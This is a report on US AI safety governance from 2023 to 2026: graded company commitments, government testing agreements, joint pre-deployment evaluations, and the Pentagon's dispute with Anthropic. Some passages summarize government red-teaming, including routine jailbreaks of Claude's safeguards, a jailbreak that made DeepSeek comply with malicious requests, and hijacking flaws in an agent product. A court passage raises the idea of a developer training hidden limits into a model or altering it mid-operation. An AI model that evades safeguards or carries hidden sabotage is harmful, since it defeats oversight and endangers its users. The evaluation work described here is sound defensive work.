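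A company can also look better in its documents than it does in practice. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, based on its report on its o1 model. A few months before o1 appeared, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a single week. Transformer quoted a passage in which a whistleblower said, "We basically failed at the process." The researchers excluded news reports, so they could not take this into account.

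The two assessments even disagree about what OpenAI's bounties for outsiders covered. Transformer reported that they did not cover problems with the company's models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for covering them.

Some low scores may not reflect broken promises. The researchers judged Microsoft mainly on Phi-4, a small model far from the frontier. The July 2023 commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, so Microsoft may have had no duty to test Phi-4 for every danger on the list.

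The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. OpenAI had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before it made any promise to the White House, and every company has a commercial reason to advertise what its models can do. Measuring the commitments' effect would require knowing what the signatories would have done without them. The researchers recommended that future commitments name specific actions and require companies to report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after signing.

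### Later scores

Other researchers have since graded AI companies on broader criteria than the 2023 promises. The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter calling for a pause, asked a panel of experts to judge companies' safety practices in July and December 2025. No company received higher than a C+ either time. Google DeepMind improved from a C− to a C.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a team that included two of the researchers behind the White House study, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in December 2025. The team changed the questions and the set of companies between those editions, so the two averages are not directly comparable. But some companies scored in both years did much worse, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31.

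### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google scored 86% for public reporting, based on documents it had published by the end of 2024. Three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a safety report. Google had promised the White House to publish one for significant new models, and had made similar promises about transparency at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

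Google told TechCrunch in early April 2025 that the model was still "experimental," that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it planned to publish the report when the model became generally available. But Google had opened the model to users of its free Gemini app within days of the launch, so the release was wider than the limited test a developer might reasonably run before finishing a product.

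Google published a short report on April 16, 22 days after the release, with little detail about safety tests. A longer version followed on April 28, more than a month after users could first try the model. In it, Google said the model had become significantly better at tasks related to hacking but had not reached the level that the company considered critical.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside experts had tested the model.

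Whether Google broke the White House commitments is debatable. Gemini 2.5 Pro led several public rankings at its release, so it was very probably powerful enough to be covered. But the commitments set no deadline for a report and did not say whether an experimental version counted as a public release. Google could therefore publish late without clearly breaking its promise, although a report is much less useful once people are already using the model.

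OpenAI published no report at all for GPT-4.1, which it released that April, saying that the model was not at the frontier. Both companies decided for themselves when their promises applied.

The British lawmakers also wanted to know whether Google had let governments test Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, but only after the release. Google did not yet have an agreement to give the American testing center early access to its models.

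## Testing agreements under two administrations, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the federal center then called the AI Safety Institute. They kept working with it after the Trump administration gave it a new name and mission in 2025. By then some companies wanted a federal rule overriding state AI laws, known as preemption, in return for federal testing.

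### A testing office inside NIST

The Commerce Department announced the institute on November 1, 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. According to the Department of Commerce (2023), the institute would help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to test for new risks.

The announcement coincided with an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain was setting up its own AI safety institute. At the summit, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta backed a non-binding agreement on government testing, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said governments should not rely on the companies "to mark their own homework".

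In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, explained why it belonged in NIST. NIST had done basic research for more than a century, and she wanted research, testing and written guidance to inform one another. NIST had also worked with companies on a widely used framework for managing AI risks. Kelly said the institute was not a regulator partly because frontier models were changing so quickly that it had to be nimble.

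The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also supported the institute. It thought voluntary standards would especially help ordinary businesses that wanted to use AI but could not design their own tests.

The institute could not fine companies, so they had less to fear from it. But Kelly said that it worked very closely with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office then collecting the mandatory reports on large training runs, and that the two learned from each other's efforts.

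The institute recruited some respected researchers. Its head of safety, Paul Christiano, had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. The institute also opened an office in the San Francisco area, near the main developers, which the Department of Commerce announced in May 2024.

Kelly said in July 2024 that "all of the leading frontier model developers" had committed to work with the institute on tests before release. She cited the White House commitments and a G7 code of conduct. This was a generous reading of the White House commitments, which had not promised officials any access to models. A month later, two companies signed agreements that gave the institute access.

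### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memorandums set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and for the institute and the companies to research together how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

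The memorandums were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), and neither the government nor the companies published the full text. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) pointed out that the announcement did not mention any penalty for ignoring the institute's findings or define which findings would require a company to act. The announcement also did not specify how long the testers would have with each model.

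Haven, who had worked on election and conflict policy at Meta, expected practical difficulties too. The companies would have to fit testing into their release schedules, and the institute would have to hire experts who could earn close to $1 million a year in industry. A company could save time by simply handing over a model, but it would learn little from the testing. Regular discussions with the testers would be more useful to both sides but would take more of the company's time and reveal more about its technology.

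The agreements came as California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI had opposed it a week earlier, arguing that the federal government should handle the risks it covered. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* quotes Sam Altman as saying of the new agreement that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the agreements.

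The timing suggests that OpenAI saw federal testing partly as an alternative to state law. That motive explains less well why Anthropic signed the same kind of agreement, since Anthropic had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### The first joint tests

That autumn the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. The institutes shared their findings with each developer before it released its model. They published the results four weeks after Sonnet's release and almost two weeks after o1's.

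Both models were tested in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. In many of these tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning it could take actions on a computer. It proposed a command, the testers' software ran it in an isolated environment and returned the result, and the model proposed its next step. In a typical hacking task, the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a target system.

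The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) compared Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its previous version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared OpenAI's o1 with all four of those models. The main numbers below come from the institutes' two reports, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

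| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best model compared with Sonnet | o1 | Best model compared with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (U.S.) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (U.S.) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

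In the test on improving a machine-learning model, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the largest improvement people had achieved. The other rows show the share of tasks a model completed.

o1 differed most clearly from the comparison models in the American hacking test. It solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including every one that any comparison model solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them did. But it had ten attempts at each challenge, and no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. The institutes concluded that o1 was otherwise largely on a par with models already available.

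Many of the smaller differences in scores mean little. The British set for the o1 exercise included only 13 apprentice-level hacking tasks, so each was worth almost eight percentage points. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on tasks at that level in November and 46% a month later, when it served as a comparison for o1. The testers may have changed their software in between. The o1 technical report also gives two different scores for o1 at this level, 46% in the summary and 36% in the results section.

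In biology, Sonnet performed well below human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions about practical research. But when the American testers gave it software for analyzing biological data, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Such tools also improved o1's results. Testing a model without the tools a scientist would give it can therefore understate its abilities. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

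The institutes also tried to get around Sonnet's safeguards. The American testers used publicly known methods and succeeded in most cases. The British testers, who also had private methods, routinely succeeded. They said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Anthropic released the model anyway, and nothing in the agreement required it to wait. The institutes noted that a developer may have other ways to prevent misuse.

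In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that the model was safe to release. They had tested the model in a few subject areas for a limited time, and they expected users to find better ways to use it and get around its safeguards. They had also spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, so a determined user with more money might get more out of the model.

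The o1 results had further limits. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an early version that had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. They adapted their own software to help it, but said a better-optimized version might do better on many tests. Most of UK AISI's hacking tasks required only beginner or apprentice skills. Two required expert skills, and none required the skills of a government hacking team.

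Experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the U.S. tests of o1's hacking ability, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Eleven years after the PRISM disclosures, OpenAI was letting NSA staff help examine a model before its release. They were examining what the model could do, and the published methods did not involve any customer data.

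### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta did not sign testing agreements with the American institute in 2024, but all three joined its consortium. NIST (2023) had invited organizations to help develop ways of evaluating AI, and about 280 joined, including universities, banks and health care companies. Members worked in groups on subjects such as biosecurity and did not have to give the institute a model, so joining involved much less risk than signing a testing agreement. Membership also offered some good publicity. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, for example, Adobe said it was "honored" to join.

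Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was the only leading developer to have given the British government's institute access to its models before release, according to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models without first allowing time for British testing. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". By June, both companies had shared models with the institute, according to Haven, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had done so before a release.

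Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that Meta did not take part in the British tests because AI companies could not jump through hoops in every country and Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. This does not explain why Meta then signed no testing agreement with that institute. One possible reason is that Meta published the weights of its main models at the time, so officials could test them after release without its permission. But they could not test them before release, which matters more when a company cannot take back a model's weights.

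Neither Google nor Microsoft has publicly explained why it didn't sign an agreement in 2024. Microsoft mostly sold OpenAI's frontier models, which OpenAI's agreement already covered, so it may have seen little need for its own agreement. Google's absence is harder to explain because the company was willing to let a government test its models and had the staff to support the work.

Google also became less open about its testing in Britain. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did not say whether either government's institute had tested the model, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). That August, Google told Fortune that the British institute's checks were part of its "development process" (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). This was a little misleading, because Google had shared the model with the institute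 only after releasing it.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The institute's future looked doubtful in early 2025. President Trump had revoked the order behind much of its work, and Kelly left in February. That month Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. According to news reports, the institute could also lose many of its recent hires to job cuts at NIST.

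Congress had never passed a law establishing the institute, so the administration could have closed it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* argued for keeping it, on the grounds that releasing untrustworthy models without adequate review would scare away customers. This argument appealed to the new administration's aim of selling American AI.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the office but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), he gave the center six tasks:

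- act as the AI industry's main contact in the government for testing and research;
- carry out unclassified evaluations of AI abilities and national security risks, such as those involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons;
- lead evaluations of American and adversaries' AI systems;
- work with other agencies on evaluations;
- make voluntary agreements with companies;
- develop guidelines with NIST and ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

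The center kept doing the work that mattered most to OpenAI and Anthropic. It still tested models for dangerous abilities, relied on voluntary agreements and had no power to punish anyone. It also continued to work with the British institute.

Lutnick dropped "safety" from the institute's name, and his list did not include authenticating AI-generated content, one of its original purposes. Kelly had wanted allied governments to agree on how to measure risks, so that a company would not face a different test in each country, whereas Lutnick wanted American standards to prevail. American developers could benefit from either approach, but foreign governments had less reason to accept results from an office promoting American standards.

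In September 2025 the center, which had begun to put more emphasis on foreign models, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The comparison was useful to anyone choosing a model and helped the American companies that had agreed to testing compete with a Chinese rival.

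The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, expanded the center's role. The center would lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It would also help protect critical infrastructure from hackers, prepare for AI incidents, set standards for high-security data centers and gather intelligence on foreign AI projects. The plan supported research on understanding AI systems and keeping them under human control, which had been central to the old institute's idea of safety.

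The center's budget was small for its work. In mid-2025 it received $10 million a year, about a tenth as much as the British institute, according to FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The ratio is rough because the memo compares the center's annual budget with the British institute's initial funding of £100 million. Kelly's interviewer at CSIS had put British spending at £50 million a year, or about $65 million, which would still be more than six times the center's budget.

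The memo proposed an enlarged center costing $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Security was a large part of the reason. Some tests require full access to a model's weights, and the memo warned that holding weights would carry an unacceptable risk of theft unless the center had a computing facility able to resist foreign governments.

By May 2026, when three more companies signed agreements, the center had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The new terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies gave the government more access or less.

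### Security flaws found in 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and the center described joint work that went beyond measuring what models could do. American and British testers had looked for weaknesses in the companies' products and protections, and the companies had fixed the weaknesses the testers found.

The center tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and websites on a person's behalf. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day of receiving the report. The British institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports, which led to further changes.

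Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The tests took place before Anthropic used the system with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic fixed individual weaknesses and also redesigned part of the system after the testers found a more general problem.

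Anthropic said the testing worked better when the government teams had extensive access over a long period. It gave them versions with different levels of protection, documents explaining how the defenses worked, and information about known weaknesses. A company worried about trade secrets would want to share as little of this as possible, but testers who know only what an ordinary user knows may spend most of their time rediscovering what the company could have told them.

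These results are better evidence for the value of federal testing than the 2024 scores, because the companies changed their products in response. But the results come from organizations that wanted the partnership to look successful. The companies could choose which problems to describe, and they described ones they had already fixed. The published accounts do not show how many serious flaws the testers missed or whether the companies left any unfixed.

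### Testing in exchange for preemption

State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in early 2025. A company that operates nationwide may have to follow every state's rules, and in practice the strictest state can set the standard for all. Congress can prevent this by preempting state laws, so some developers hoped that cooperating with federal testing would help persuade it to do so.

A promise of preemption can make a company more willing to let officials examine its models. In the earlier example with invented numbers, joining a voluntary scheme made a costly law less likely, and the firm would join if the expected harm from disclosure was below 10. If joining ruled the law out entirely, that limit would rise to 20.

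OpenAI and Google raised the subject in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, according to the House Science Committee.

OpenAI openly proposed a voluntary exchange in which companies would give the government access to their models and knowledge where appropriate, and would get relief from the 781 AI-related state bills that OpenAI had counted that year. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies would also get a single point of contact with the government, help in testing for national security risks and an easier route to federal contracts.

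Google also asked the administration to support preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, but it did not offer testing in exchange. It supported narrow national security tests by a company's "home government", whose results other countries would then accept. The main benefit to Google would therefore come abroad, where one assessment could replace many. This proposal was a little awkward because Google's home government was the United States, and the company had so far given early access to Britain. Google also opposed broad disclosure rules that might expose trade secrets.

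Anthropic asked the White House to keep and strengthen the government's ability to test models, without asking for preemption in return. So although OpenAI's submission is strong evidence that it saw testing as part of a trade, not every company that signed an agreement had the same motive.

Altman told senators in May 2025 that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very difficult, and that requiring government approval before a company released a powerful model would be disastrous. Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate for an agency to license such models. He still supported some federal role in testing, but no longer wanted the government to be able to stop a release.

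### The Senate vote and the December order

House Republicans tried to block the state laws first. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The Senate's version instead tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, because budget bills have to deal with spending or revenue.

Supporters said conflicting state rules would slow American companies down and help China. The moratorium would have given companies the relief from state rules that OpenAI had asked for, but it would not have required them to let federal staff test their models, as OpenAI had offered in return, or to meet any other federal standard.

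Opponents of the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws included Democrats, many Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and child safety groups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in The New York Times that it was "far too blunt". He wanted a federal law requiring developers to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, briefly negotiated a shorter moratorium and then turned against it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the bill.

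The effort continued after the vote. Three weeks later, the AI Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send AI-related funding. Republican leaders in Congress then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but dropped the idea in early December for lack of support.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state rules but leave states free to act on child safety and their own use of AI.

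A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order. The task force had to persuade judges that a law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and companies had to keep obeying state laws in the meantime. Those soon included new California and New York laws on frontier models. The order also did not require companies to let the government test their models.

### The case against the bargain

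Companies had a reasonable argument that the federal government should handle the most serious risks of frontier models. A state cannot easily judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A security flaw in a model is as dangerous in Ohio as in California. A small developer also has fewer lawyers than a large one to track 50 legislatures.

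But the burden was smaller than the number of state bills suggested. Legislators introduce many more bills than they pass, and by one count 38 states adopted only about 100 AI measures in 2025. Most of these dealt with matters such as deepfakes and state agencies' use of AI, and had little to do with how companies train or test frontier models.

The center looked for national security risks, so federal testing could not replace many of the laws that companies wanted to escape. The center didn't investigate the harms that worried state legislators, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself or an employer's software rejecting older applicants.

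The exchange would also have been uneven. A state law binds a company until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, and officials can penalize violations. A company could end a voluntary testing agreement at any time and did not have to fix anything the testers found. If Congress had canceled the state laws in return for such agreements, it would have had no simple way to restore those laws when a company withdrew.

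A better version of the bargain would have made testing compulsory, or exempted a company from state rules only while it cooperated. Amodei's proposal for a federal transparency law was closer to this, because it would have been mandatory. The center would also have needed far more than $10 million a year to take over work from 50 states.

The moratorium and the December order also made it harder to encourage testing, because they offered relief from state laws to every developer, whether or not it let officials examine its models. Joining a voluntary scheme would add to a firm's burdens without giving it any more relief, so the firm would need some other reason to cooperate, such as a federal contract.

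## Contract terms and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 the leading AI developers were willing to sell to the American military, and the main question was who would decide how officials used their models. Anthropic insisted on two limits, and in early 2026 the Pentagon banned its products. Google reportedly accepted weaker limits that April, despite a protest letter from about 600 employees.

### Google drops its pledges

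On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the part of its AI principles that listed what it would not build. The list had included weapons and surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the new principles in a blog post. Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) reported that they described a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. The post did not mention the deleted promises, according to Fortune (2025). A letter to Google published by Senator Markey's office criticized the new language as vague.

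Competition with rival countries is a plausible reason to help the American military. It explains less well why Google dropped its promise on surveillance. That promise had ruled out only tools that broke accepted norms, and a company can support democracies without building them.

The change did not commit Google to any weapons work, but employees could no longer argue that a weapons contract broke Google's published rules.

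### The Pentagon's four awards

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025), so a company could receive much less.

Anthropic was an established supplier before the dispute began. American intelligence and defense agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Officials had also cleared the company to support top secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is also the best public record of the dispute.

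Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk when it cleared the company or when it awarded the 2025 contract.

### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on what officials may do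 with a model.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each prohibition. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told officials that AI made possible forms of it that existing law "was not written to address". Officials may lawfully hold far more information about Americans than their analysts could read, but a model could read all of it, so a clause that permits any lawful use does not protect against such surveillance.

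Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" when he met Amodei on February 24. But he said that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them, and that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Elected leaders and their appointees, not a company's executives, answer for military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander can't make plans that depend on a supplier's permission.

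Officials grew more suspicious because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about its use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

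The prohibitions gave Anthropic less control than either side's public statements implied. The company could not see what officials typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so it could not have vetoed an operation in progress. For the same reason, the prohibitions protected Americans only as long as officials chose to obey them.

### From ultimatum to designation

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential.

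Accounts differ on when the designation happened because officials carried it out in stages. The dates below come from the court record.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses the Pentagon's terms |
| February 27 | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation |
| March 2 | Michael completes a four-page memo giving the reasons for it |
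| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives notice of it |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in two courts |

Bot Mutiny, summarizing a later court opinion, dates the removal order to March 6.

Trump posted his order on social media more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. Hegseth then went beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, saying that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defense. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, an account of a July hearing in the case, Parloff (2026) called the designation unprecedented.

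On March 2, Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, but the negotiations continued. On March 4, the day the company received notice, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said the two sides were "very close".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). One dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions made under it. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the exclusion in California and Washington at the same time, and the two courts reached opposite results.

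Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company had stated its limits openly and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. She also found that the law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

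The government changed its account of the danger during the case. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future versions. A developer could in theory train a hidden limit into a new version. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was in itself no riskier than any other company's, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

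Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin did not accept every claim, and she stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon. In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude if it didn't meet the department's needs, Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical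 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

On September 25 the judges ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the majority reasoned that the Pentagon needs new versions because it cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older and narrower law.

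They did disagree with her about free speech. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. There is evidence for both views. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its security clearance, which suggests that the refusal mattered more than its opinions. But the Pentagon could have simply bought from another company, and its memo cited Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for going further.

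Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception, because it appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage", and thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quoted Hegseth's response to the ruling, that the Pentagon "does what is right for the Country and our Warriors". *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the trade group CCIA was concerned about the ruling.

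Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its challenge, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision, according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

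For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling prevents it from enforcing the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic, which had been the larger threat to the company. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, and the company estimated that together they could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

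### Other agencies and Anthropic

Several agencies cut off Claude within days of Trump's order, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Lin's March ruling suspended the order, and some agencies were soon working with Anthropic again. By mid-April the NSA and NASA had begun using Claude Mythos, the company's new model, according to news reports cited by Lin. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had banned the company. The White House budget office was also preparing rules to let other agencies use Mythos.

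Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of its systems, including those unrelated to combat. That made it harder for the government to argue that it could distrust a supplier in combat and still use its model to look for software flaws.

The administration remained divided in September. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the department's ban on Anthropic's products despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The testing center in Lutnick's department had kept its agreement with Anthropic after the ban.

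### Google's classified agreement

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work. The contract is not public, but according to press reports, it allows the Pentagon to use the models for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, both sides agreed that neither mass surveillance within the United States nor autonomous weapons would be an intended or proper use of the models "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

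These limits cover the same subjects as Anthropic's but are much weaker. Anthropic's terms prohibited two uses outright, while Google's reported wording permits autonomous weapons if there is "appropriate" oversight. Pentagon policy already required appropriate human judgment over the use of force, so Google seems to have gained little beyond what the military had already promised. It is also unclear from the reported wording whether oversight would make mass surveillance acceptable. If officials violated either limit, Google could complain but could not overrule them.

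About 600 Google employees had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that Google could not monitor how officials used its models on classified networks, so it could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by refusing the work. Anthropic's experience supports their argument, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. Google might be able to place employees with security clearances on a project, but they could not freely tell their colleagues what they saw.

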